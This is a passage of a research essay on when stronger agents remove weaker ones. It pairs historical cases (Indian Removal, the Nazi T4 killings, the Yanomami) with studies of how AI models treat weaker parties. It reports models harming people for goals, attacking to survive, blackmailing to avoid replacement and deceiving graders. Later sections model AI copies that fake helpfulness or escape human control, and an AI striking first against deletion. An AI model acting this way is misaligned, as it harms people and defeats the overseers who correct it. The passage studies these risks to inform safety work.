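*The Institutional Foundations of Religious Freedom* (Koyama, 2021) connects this to the kind of rules a state uses. Identity rules treat people differently depending on their group, while general rules apply to everyone equally. For example, under identity rules in medieval Europe, Jews could not hire Christians, and courts would not enforce a business partnership between people of different faiths.

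Weak states relied on identity rules, which treat people differently depending on their group, because they couldn't enforce one law on everybody. They also needed religious leaders to tell people that the ruler deserved obedience, so they couldn't treat all faiths alike. Daily life could still be peaceful. Roman rulers left most local cults alone, but they persecuted Christians when they thought Christians endangered the empire.

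Koyama argues that such a system sustains itself, so a tolerant ruler can't simply abolish it. Charles II of England favoured religious freedom in the 1660s and 1670s but did little to stop the imprisonment of dissenting Protestants or the execution of Catholics. By the nineteenth century the system had changed, and a king who objected to equal rights for Catholics couldn't stop Catholics from gaining them.

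General rules may be safer than a charter for one minority because breaking them threatens more people. A king who cancels the charter breaks his word only to that minority, but if he ignores a property law that covers everyone, every owner has a reason to resist, which raises K, the removal cost. Koyama's evidence comes from historical cases, and general rules spread alongside trade, economic growth and new ideas, so it is hard to say how much protection the rules themselves provided. General rules also protect only the people whom the law recognises as members.

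### Native nations on land wanted for cotton

The early United States mostly bought land from Native nations instead of seizing it. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, attribute this partly to the new government's weakness. It had little money and no standing army, and it feared that Native nations would side with a European power. By 1790 it had concluded that buying land was cheaper than taking it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war fought for a few intruders on Native land would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

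Treaties therefore protected Native land while K was high. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act*, the government did little to make settlers obey them. Over the next forty years, the Native nations lost bargaining power while their land became more valuable. Southern planters wanted to use enslaved people to grow cotton on it, and prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in the late 1820s. Teach US History's *Andrew Jackson and Indian Removal* quotes President Andrew Jackson telling Congress that removal would let Mississippi and Alabama "advance rapidly in population, wealth, and power".

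The planters had no use for the people who lived there. Jenkins and Gray (2023), in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, quote Senator John Forsyth of Georgia, who called them "useless and burthensome". The Cherokees had adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one and published a newspaper, but neither gave the planters a reason to want them to stay. In the removal rule, b was close to zero and c was rising.

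Southern politicians got around the treaties by extending the laws of Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi over Native territory, which turned members of sovereign nations into state residents with limited rights. Jackson then told them to submit to those laws or leave. People who came under state law without full rights lost the protection of their separate status and gained little in return, even though the change looked like a move from identity rules to general ones.

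The Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97, after the Speaker had broken three ties to keep it from failing. Northern towns and churches sent many petitions against it, and congressmen who voted for it in districts that opposed Jackson did worse at the next election. As with wolves, the strongest support for protecting the tribes came from people who lived far away and bore none of the burden, but in this case they failed to prevent removal.

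The Indian Removal Act let the president offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the East. It required their consent, but his agents obtained signatures with bribes and threats. Only 300 to 500 of about 21,000 Cherokees attended the meeting that produced the Cherokee treaty, and the principal chief rejected the treaty. The Senate approved it by 31 votes to 15, and it would have fallen short of the required two-thirds if one senator had switched sides. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but this did not stop the removal.

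Jenkins and Gray collect estimates of how many people died. The estimates cover slightly different periods, and the Creek figure measures the fall in population rather than deaths.

| Nation | People before removal | Deaths or population loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choctaws | about 20,000 | about 2,500 |
| Chickasaws | about 4,000 | 500–600 |
| Creeks | about 24,000 | 20–30% |
| Seminoles | 5,000–6,000 | 900–2,000 |
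| Cherokees | about 21,000 | about 5,000 |

*The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) puts Cherokee deaths from removal considerably below the 4,000 that historians commonly cite. It finds that the Cherokees' largest economic loss was land they were never paid for, followed by lost farm output.

The New York Times' *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s* (2020), a review of a book by the historian Claudio Saunt, reports that the government budgeted $500,000 for removal and spent about $75 million to expel 80,000 people, or more than $900 a person. The vote in Congress was so close that it might have refused if it had known the cost, but the people who wanted the land did not pay most of the bill. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44% of the total social cost of removing the Cherokees. Planters gained the land,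 and so did investors in New York and abroad, who helped to finance the process, as Saunt explains in a conversation published by Lee and Saunt. A stronger group may therefore carry out a removal that loses it money overall, if the members who gain can pass K on to the rest.

Native people in Michigan fared better. Officials urged them to go west in 1838, but only 651 of about 8,000 moved. By 1850, some 6,000 lived on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think Native people there could resist removal mainly because fewer settlers wanted land with Michigan's soil and climate. Buying land may also have helped, since it gave them the same kind of title that settlers held, and officials who cancelled it would have alarmed other owners.

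The planters wanted the labour of enslaved Black people, so they moved them onto the land from which the government had expelled Native people. In 1869, the abolitionist Frederick Douglass said that Black Americans had escaped being killed off like Native Americans only because white Americans had them "so close under your arm". Being needed kept enslaved people alive and protected them from expulsion, but it did not let them live their own lives.

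### Disabled people in Nazi Germany

Caring for patients in German asylums cost money, though the patients lived on no land that anyone wanted. In 1920 the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the lawyer Karl Binding published an argument for killing people they considered unworthy of life. Hoche estimated that keeping each patient he called an "idiot" cost 1,300 marks a year. A school arithmetic book used under the Nazis included a problem about how many homes the state could build for the price of one asylum.

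In October 1939, Adolf Hitler signed a note that authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable, and backdated it to the start of the war. The programme, now known as T4, gassed 70,273 people by August 1941, according to its own statisticians. They assumed that each victim would have lived another ten years and cost 3.50 Reichsmarks a day, and calculated a total saving of about 885 million Reichsmarks, or 88.5 million a year, roughly a thousandth of Germany's national income. Planners also wanted the hospital beds for wounded soldiers.

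Hitler never legalised the killings, so the victims still had the protection of the criminal law. The staff therefore worked in secret and sent families false death certificates. When Lothar Kreyssig, a judge responsible for patients under guardianship, protested and accused the programme's head of murder, the justice ministry pushed him into retirement. K was low because the victims already lived in institutions, which handed them over by the busload. Strong states had made Jews safer after 1600, but here a strong state committed the crimes it should have prosecuted, and its strength made mass murder easier.

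On 3 August 1941, Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the state's killing of patients. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, old people and soldiers who came home disabled would be in danger too. Three weeks later Hitler stopped the gassing of patients. Public anger probably influenced him, but the programme had also just reached its planners' target of about 70,000 deaths. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation, and by 1945 the death toll had probably passed 200,000.

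Galen's argument had force because anyone in his audience could become disabled, which gave healthy Germans a selfish reason to want a rule that protected the sick. An AI can't become human, so it would lack this reason to protect humans. It might still worry about becoming the weaker agent once a more capable AI existed, but that would give it a reason to protect humans only if it expected its successors to follow the same rule.

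The cost calculations affected who died. Historians who have studied surviving patient files find that doctors were much more likely to spare patients who could do useful work. But the calculations don't explain why the killing happened. Britain and the United States also had large asylums and popular eugenics movements, and neither set up a programme to kill patients. The doctors also sent Jewish patients to their deaths whether or not they could work. The Nazis had already decided that these lives had no value, and once v was zero or negative, a cost of 3.50 a day was enough to condemn someone.

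### Isolated peoples in Brazil and India

Some peoples in the Amazon and the Indian Ocean avoid all contact with outsiders, so they can't pay taxes, trade or vote. For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials sought such groups out, often to clear the way for roads and farms. Diseases such as influenza and measles then killed many of the people they contacted. The Panará came into contact with a road-building project in 1973, and only about 80 of them were alive two years later. In 1987 Brazil's agency for indigenous affairs changed its policy. It now leaves isolated groups alone unless they are in grave danger, and tries to keep outsiders off their land.

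This policy means forgoing whatever the land could yield, and gold can suddenly raise that value. The Yanomami live in the northern Amazon. Most have some contact with outsiders, but at least one isolated group lives within their territory. In the late 1980s, about 40,000 gold miners invaded, several times the number of Yanomami in Brazil. The campaign group Survival International estimates that disease and violence killed a fifth of the Yanomami there in seven years.

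After an international campaign, Brazil expelled most of the miners and in 1992 legally protected a Yanomami territory larger than Portugal. In 1993 miners killed 16 Yanomami near the village of Haximu, and Brazilian courts later convicted several of the miners of genocide.

The territory kept its legal status, but in practice its protection did not last. Gold became several times more expensive, and President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019 and wanted to open indigenous land to mining, weakened enforcement. About 20,000 miners moved in, bringing malaria and polluting rivers with mercury. In January 2023 a new government declared a health emergency over the malaria and hunger that followed, and began sending soldiers and police, who drove out most of the miners.

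The Yanomami had no more to offer Brazil in 1992 and 2023, when it protected them from gold miners, than in 1987 and 2019, when it did not. The price of gold and the government's willingness to stop people from mining it had changed. In 2019 the state exposed the Yanomami to harm by no longer guarding them, without ever deciding to remove them. A strong AI could likewise let humans come to harm by ignoring what other AIs did to them.

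India has continued to protect the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal and probably number between 50 and 200. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders, the government ended its regular gift-giving visits in the 1990s, and boats patrol the surrounding waters. When islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018, the authorities brought no charges against them and left his body where it was. India gives up very little by doing this, because the island covers only about 60 square kilometres and has no known mineral wealth or good harbour.

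Great Nicobar, farther south, lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In 2022 the Indian government gave environmental approval to a port, airport, power station and town covering about 166 square kilometres of the island. Great Nicobar is home to the Shompen, a few hundred people who mostly avoid outsiders. The government says the project will not displace them, but 39 genocide scholars warned in 2024 that the project would be a death sentence for the Shompen, mainly because of disease. India patrols North Sentinel but has been willing to take this risk on Great Nicobar, where the land is worth more.

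### Interests, beliefs and enforcement

Greed and ideology explain different aspects of the harm. Material interests explain well where removal happened and who suffered first. Georgia's land attracted more settlers than Michigan's, gold brought miners to the Yanomami, and patients who could work were more likely to survive. This fits the model of resource rents, in which people are in most danger when they produce little and live on something valuable.

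Beliefs better explain why the stronger side considered removal at all. Georgia planters would also have gained by driving white smallholders off good cotton land, but nobody proposed removing them. Forsyth could call Native Americans a burden because he regarded them as an inferior race. Such beliefs may partly have served as an excuse for taking the land, and it is hard to tell how sincere they were.

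Statistics from Congress don't settle the matter. Jenkins and Gray found that a congressman's ideology predicted his vote on removal better than his party, his state's position on slavery or the petitions from his district did. But they measured ideology by his votes on other bills, so the score may reflect his voters' economic interests as well as his principles, and it doesn't measure his views on race.

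Where protection lasted, either the land was worth little to outsiders or someone powerful kept enforcing the rules against those who stood to gain from breaking them. The Sentinelese have had both protections, while the Yanomami have had only enforcement, and only under some governments. Treaties and criminal laws did little once the state itself wanted to remove a group, although public protest may have shortened the gassing of patients and nearly defeated the Removal Act.

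The Cherokees petitioned the Supreme Court and the Seminoles fought a war from 1835 to 1842, but neither nation had the power to prevent its removal. Groups this weak also needed people in the stronger group to protest or enforce the rules on their behalf. Brazilian police enforced the rules for the Yanomami, and northern churches, whose members could vote, protested for the Cherokees. Humans facing a much stronger AI would need similar allies among the AIs, or would need the AI in charge to care about them.

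## Testing how current AI systems treat weaker parties

Experiments can partly answer whether an AI in charge would care about weaker parties. Researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of shared resources, had them bargain with weaker opponents, and made them choose between people and their own goals. Most of these tests measure how much the models take, not whether they would get rid of anyone.

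### What a good test would need

A test of tolerance needs a weaker party that burdens the AI in some way and an AI that can end the burden by removing or restricting that party. If the weaker party can veto the outcome or punish the AI, the AI may be holding back only to avoid the veto or punishment.

The test also has to vary the size of the cost, because a model that tolerates a cost of 1 may not tolerate 50, and testing one level can't show where its behavior would change. It also needs a comparison in which the same cost comes from something nobody would mind removing, such as a broken machine. Otherwise a model that hesitates to remove anything will seem to be treating the weaker agent kindly.

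### Kings who ruin themselves

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game of up to 12 rounds in which some models have power over others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool is gone for good if they leave less than $12. Each player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave. In one version, three "peasants" first take up to $30 each, and then a "king" can take everything that remains.

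A selfish king has good reason not to take everything. Suppose the peasants together take $30 of the $120 each round. If the king takes another $30, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and he earns 10 + 15 = 25 every round. If he takes all $90 that the peasants left, he earns 30 once and nothing afterwards.

Many of the kings emptied the pool anyway. Across eleven models, the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 72.7% lower with a king than among equals, and 87.3% lower if the king could also lie about the size of the pool. With a boss, who could take no more than $30, it was 34.5% lower. With GPT-5, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every game with a boss, but only 3.8 rounds on average with a king. With GPT-4o, it lasted all 12 rounds in every game with an honest king.

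These kings ruined themselves along with the peasants, so the result is better evidence about their judgement than about their concern for others. When asked separately, the six models that Borah tested chose the more profitable long-run strategy at least 92% of the time, but most didn't follow it as kings. GPT-4o's restraint isn't clear evidence of concern either. In a game that lasted to the end, its king took little until the final round and then took a large share, much as Olson's rulers turned to plunder when they expected to lose power. Borah also ran only five games per model in each version.

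The game comes from an experiment with human players by the economists James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Human kings took $18.16 on average when the money began as common property, but only $0.63 when the other players had contributed it from their own money, although the payoffs were equivalent. At least for human rulers, this supports the claim a reader made to Yudkowsky that letting humans keep what they have is easier than giving them something new. Borah didn't run the second version with AI models.

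### Stronger bargainers take more

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. The models divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided which public projects to fund. More capable models increased the total gain and took more from weaker opponents.

The weaker side can end up better or worse off as a result. Suppose two equal models would split a gain of 100 evenly. If a stronger model replaces one of them and raises the gain to 120, the weaker model benefits if the stronger one takes 65 but loses if it takes 75. Zhang and colleagues find that the most capable current models have already shifted from fair to exploitative play.

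It is less clear which games lead to the most exploitation. The paper's abstract reports that differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. The thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in treaties. It measured exploitation against standard definitions of a fair deal, so the answer may depend on the measure.

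Other studies disagree about how much capability matters. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that stronger models consistently took more from weaker ones. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, in 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations, a model's developer was a better predictor of who gained than the model's capability. The prompt's instructions on how patient to be had the largest effect on how the gains were divided.

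Training can affect how hard a model bargains more than its size does. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained to bargain through reinforcement learning. After training, it extracted more than twice as much as far larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4. A developer who rewards a model for winning deals may therefore make it a tougher bargainer without making it more capable in general.

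Hard bargaining is much milder than removing the weaker party. A negotiator that takes 80% of the gain still leaves the other side 20%, and needs its agreement. In the supply-chain study, the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time. None of these games let the stronger side take the goods and get rid of its opponent.

### What happens when the stakes rise

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Human proposers typically offer 40–50%. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave six models between $10 and $10,000 to divide with a person or another AI, and repeated each combination 50 times. The table's last two columns give changes in percentage points.

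| Model | Average share offered | Each tenfold rise in stakes | Human instead of AI opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | +12.9 |

Four of the six models offered a smaller share, though not necessarily less money, as the stakes rose. On the average trend, DeepSeek offered about $4 out of $10 but about $2,500 out of $10,000. Four models were also more generous to humans, while Gemma was much less generous to them.

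These offers are weak evidence of concern for the other player because that player can refuse. The models' explanations for generous offers often mentioned the risk of rejection. A game in which the other player must accept any offer would be more informative. The models are also small or old by current standards, and no money changed hands.

### People against the AI's goals

Other tests make a model choose between people's welfare and its own survival or task. *The PacifAIst Benchmark* (2025) has 700 such scenarios. In one, an AI runs a power grid during a heatwave and can meet its economic targets only by cutting off vulnerable people's air conditioning. Of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose people's welfare most often (90.3%) and GPT-5 least often (79.5%).

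Single questions may be too easy a test. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 of these scenarios into text adventures that require the model to act over several turns. GPT-5's score fell from 85% on single questions to 70%, and Gemini's from 85% to 47%. GPT-5 came first in the text adventures and Gemini last, so the original ranking is a poor guide to which model would be safer in practice. In scenarios where people and the AI's task competed for resources, scores ranged from 40% to 74%.

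After GPT-5 chose to sacrifice itself to save people, it reversed that decision in 40% of cases when the researchers increased the pressure on it.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying how much a model gives up by avoiding harm. The model manages a farm, hospital or other business and can meet its goal only by harming people. The harm affects either 5% or 15% of them, and the gain is either 10% or 50%. In a control set, the same kind of choice damages only cheap furniture or other objects. The last column shows the results when the prompt also stated that only the goal mattered.

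| Model | Avoided harming people | Avoided damaging objects | Avoided harming people when only the goal mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87% | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 3% | 1% |

Claude protected furniture almost as often as people, so although it looks the kindest, much of its restraint may have been a general reluctance to do damage. However, its score of 96% left little room for a larger difference. GPT-4o distinguished people from furniture much more sharply but still harmed people more than half the time.

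All the models were less likely to choose the harmful option when more people would suffer. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models were more likely to choose it when the gain was larger, while the size of the gain made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude. The models could generally identify the more harmful option, so those that chose it mostly did not do so by mistake.

### Whether concern has a stable size

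The removal rule treats intrinsic concern, v, as a fixed amount that an agent weighs against a cost. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives some support for this. It found that when models chose between pairs of outcomes, their choices fitted a consistent ranking, and the fit was closer in more capable models. In GPT-4o's choices, the value of a life seemed to depend on the person's nationality.

That last finding may be an artefact of the questions, which didn't allow a neutral answer. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) allowed one, GPT-4o valued lives in all countries equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also allowed neutral answers when asking 24 models about their preferences, and the models chose them between 48% and 100% of the time.

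Newer models also fail a stricter test. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared them all with the same 30 alternatives. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of comparisons when it answered at once and 59% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74% with reasoning. Choosing a better version even slightly less often is enough to fail, so these models could still have rough preferences, but a precise estimate of v from such answers would be unreliable.

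*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five recent AI models treat other AIs. It provides the best evidence on how concern changes when helping means giving up more. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 moderated a conversation in which one AI was abusing another, and stepping in meant leaving between 0 and 200 other conversations unchecked. In three of the six abusive conversations tested, Claude always stepped in when fewer than three others would go unchecked, and did so less often as that number rose. The number made no difference in the remaining three.

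Claude's concern also depended on who would benefit. When another AI needed resources, Claude shared them 51% of the time if the other AI was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but 15% of the time if it was Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. In experiments on other models, Claude worried more about larger ones. It said that lying to a very small model was not "a meaningful ethical issue". Size may be a reasonable clue to whether a model can suffer, but an AI that cared less about simpler minds could be dangerous to humans if it came to see human minds as simpler.

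### When removal is an option

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. Either agent could attack and kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in 50%. Two Claude models and three other GPT models never attacked.

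All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. A model that attacked a third of the time would have about a 9% chance of not attacking at all in six trials. The agents were equally powerful and facing death, so the experiment doesn't test whether a secure agent would kill to avoid a small cost.

Tests involving humans are rarer. *Survival Games* simulates people and AIs who need the same scarce food, but it focuses on choices such as theft and deception. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which models blackmailed people, or let them die, to avoid being replaced. Those people threatened the model's existence rather than imposing a small cost on it.

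### Role-play, test awareness and prompts

A model may treat any of these scenarios as fiction. When Masumori and Ikegami's prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of the money when playing for itself, but about 20% when advising a person. The added instruction in ManagerBench had a similarly large effect on Gemini.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for two models and got nearly the same results, so those models' behavior didn't just come from stories about greedy kings. But given the large shifts elsewhere, a model's treatment of weaker parties may depend heavily on who writes its instructions.

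Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In Cassel and colleagues' study, fewer than 1% of transcripts mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but a model can suspect this without mentioning it. That suspicion might make a model behave better, to impress its examiners, or worse, because it assumes that nobody will get hurt.

### A test that would fill the gap

A better experiment would give a model lasting control over a real resource and let it remove people who use part of that resource. A computer cluster would work well, and Cassel and colleagues have already tested models on a real job queue.

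1. The model runs a cluster of 1,000 machines for several weeks, and its operators score it on how many research jobs it finishes.
2. Volunteers use some of the machines for their own projects, which do nothing for the model's score.
3. The model may leave the volunteers alone, slow their work, move them to a few reserved machines or delete their accounts and files. The volunteers know this could happen, and the researchers keep hidden backups.
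4. In comparison runs, forgotten programs that belong to nobody use the same number of machines.
5. The researchers raise that number from one run to the next until the model removes whatever is using them.

Discounting hardly matters over a few weeks. If T is the number of days left, removal is worthwhile when T(c − b − v) > K. Here b is zero, so the model should remove the forgotten programs once c exceeds K/T, and the people once c exceeds K/T + v. If it removes the programs when they use 10 machines but the people only when they use 60, then v, its concern for the people, is equivalent to about 50 machines.

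This estimate works only if K is the same in both cases. A model might predict a larger punishment for deleting people's files than for deleting old programs, and the estimate would then count avoiding punishment as concern. The researchers should therefore vary how likely the operators are to check. If the number of machines falls from 50 to 5 when nobody will check, most of the apparent concern was an effort to avoid punishment.

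They could also repeat the test on 10,000 machines. If the model's concern for the volunteers were worth a fixed amount, it would still protect 50 machines' worth of use, but if that concern grew with the model's wealth, it would protect about 500. The first case is like valuing humanity at one spare star system, and the second is like setting aside a fixed share of everything for humanity. In other runs, the volunteers could do useful work for the model and then stop, to test whether it keeps them once the benefit they provide, b, falls to zero.

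Each condition needs several differently worded prompts and about 300 runs. If a model never removed anyone in 300 runs, its true rate would probably be below 1% in that condition. To check whether a model acts differently when it suspects a test, researchers could compare the results with records of how the same model treats ordinary users when it manages real clusters. They should also keep some versions of the test unpublished so that developers can't train models to pass them. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether their concern for people grows or shrinks as they become more capable.

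## Building in incentives through law, exchange and dependence

An AI that cared little about people might still leave them alone if it would lose by removing them. Designers could try to arrange this by keeping AI systems dependent on human help, which raises b, the benefit the systems get from people each period. Governments could try to use laws to make trade with people more profitable than war. Researchers have recently modelled both approaches, and the two partly conflict.

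### Helping humans as insurance

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, and often the same data centres, so a single bug, hack or power failure can disable them all at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines what happens if humans then choose which copies to restore.

They treat AI as a population under natural selection. A lineage is a family of copies that inherit the same behaviour, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. Each generation works like this:

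1. Each copy either helps humans or puts everything into making more copies of itself. Helping costs it a share x of its growth.
2. With probability p, a failure hits every copy in the lineage.
3. After a failure, humans restore each helpful copy with probability s and each unhelpful copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward help.
4. The lineage may also be able to repair itself.

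The AI systems needn't plan any of this, because lineages that leave more copies simply become more common. If a share f of a lineage's copies help, its long-run growth rate is

p log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fx)].

Here m is the number of copies that an unhelpful copy leaves in a normal generation. After a failure, human restoration adds H copies and self-repair adds A. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so one very bad generation can wipe out the gains from many good ones.

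Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of growth. Suppose also that humans always restore the copies that helped, and only those, and that the AI can't repair itself. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. A lineage in which every copy helps survives but grows more slowly between failures. The fastest-growing lineage has 20% of its copies helping. Over 50 generations with one failure, it ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage in which every copy helps, even though humans restore only a fifth of its copies.

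In general, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

f* = p/x − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

where h = A/H is self-repair as a fraction of human repair. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no help at all. The table keeps p at 2% and x at 10%.

| Accuracy of human rewards (s) | Self-repair relative to human repair (h) | Share of copies that help (f*) |
|---|---|---|
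| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

For any help to survive, the accuracy of human rewards must exceed

[(1 − p)x(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)x + 2p],

which is 85.5% in this example if the AI can't repair itself. Self-repair must also stay below

(2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)x] − (1 − s),

or about 20% of human repair even if humans never make a mistake. An AI could therefore lose its incentive to help long before it could manage without people.

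The incentive is much weaker if all copies in a lineage act alike, because the lineage then can't insure itself by having only a few of them help. By Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, all help in the example ends once self-repair reaches just 0.6% of human repair. Copies of one model often behave alike, so the 20% limit may be far too optimistic.

Rewards in ordinary times are a stronger tool. Suppose humans give extra computing power to the copies they judge helpful, raising those copies' growth by a fraction B. Let s be the accuracy of those judgments and x the fraction of growth a copy loses by helping. If (2s − 1)B is at least x, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps, however good the AI is at repairing itself. With 90% accuracy and a 10% loss of growth from helping, a reward of 12.5% is enough. But this works only while humans have something to give that the AI can't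 get more easily elsewhere.

### When the AI helps but humans still die out

Selection can favour some help without favouring enough of it for humans to survive. In the model, the human growth rate is

growth without AI + exposure × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm],

where exposure rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, humans need f* to exceed

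f_req = harm / (benefit + harm).

If an unhelpful copy does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, f_req is one third. In the example above, f* is at most 20%, so it never reaches f_req. If the harm is only a ninth of the benefit, f_req is 10%, which gives the following requirements.

| | For any help to survive | For enough help |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy, with no self-repair | 85.5% | 91.5% |
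| Highest self-repair, with perfect accuracy | 20% | 10% |

With perfect accuracy and self-repair between 10% and 20% of human repair, the AI would keep doing useful things for people while the human population fell towards zero. People who saw it curing diseases might wrongly conclude that they were safe.

Humans die out in the model only if the AI population can grow faster than the human population without human repairs. An AI that can't repair itself can't drive humanity to extinction, because each failure harms it more as the human population shrinks, which gives humans a chance to recover. Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on chance. A growing human population can do more repairs, which makes helping humans more worthwhile for the AI. In 1,000 simulated runs that began from the same starting point and differed only in when failures occurred, humans got enough help within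 ten human generations in 52% of runs.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values in which the AI could not repair itself. Only 2.4% produced enough help, but a 20% reward in ordinary times raised this to 36.4%. These percentages aren't real-world probabilities, because the ranges of values are guesses. The model also leaves out deliberate removal of humans, since the AI affects human numbers only through its everyday behaviour. An AI that could plan might help until it no longer needed repairs and then stop.

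### Three ways the incentive decays

The AI may learn to repair itself. In the example with perfect accuracy, a copy earns one restoration by giving up a tenth of its growth to help humans. Once spending that tenth on spare data centres would provide more repair, selection would favour copies that spent the whole tenth there. The change would be sudden, so humans could not foresee it from a long record of helpfulness.

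Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can do only a fixed amount of repair, each copy gets less as the number of copies rises. Suppose self-repair starts at 2% of the human repair available to each copy. With ten times as many copies, it rises to 20%, and f* falls from 18% to less than 1%. A software patch that fixes every copy at once avoids this problem.

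Finally, humans may leave it to others to reward help. Checking an AI's work takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of a helpful AI. In the example, if careful people always judge correctly and the rest reward copies at random, 71% of people must be careful before selection favours any help. Lo and Zhao model this free-riding as natural selection among humans, which is far too slow to keep up with AI. But competition between companies could have the same effect within a few years if firms that skipped the checks could charge less.

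### Why harsher penalties can backfire

Humans could also penalise unhelpful systems by refusing to deploy them or by cutting their computing power. Suppose helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% and inspectors misjudge 10% of copies. A copy can also give up 15% of its growth to look helpful, or 20% to escape human control. The table shows how much of its normal growth each kind of copy keeps.

| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Faking help | Escaped |
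|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

Selection favours real help only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above 56%, helpful copies lose so much from mistaken penalties that faking help works better. Inspectors would mistake the fake help for real help and think the harsh policy had succeeded.

AI systems already try to fool their evaluators. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their activity understanding, deceiving or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the AI company Hugging Face.

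Even genuine help can disappear once the penalties end. If helping reduces the number of copies an agent produces by 5% per generation, and humans no longer favour helpful copies, the ratio of a fully helpful lineage's size to an unhelpful one's falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 generations.

### Rights that make trade worth more than war

The law treats an AI system as its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this would give a misaligned AI a reason to strike first. The company benefits from shutting the AI down, but everyone bears the risk that it will fight back.

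Their argument concerns AI that is about as capable as people and could win or lose a war against them. In each cell of the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AI gains by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

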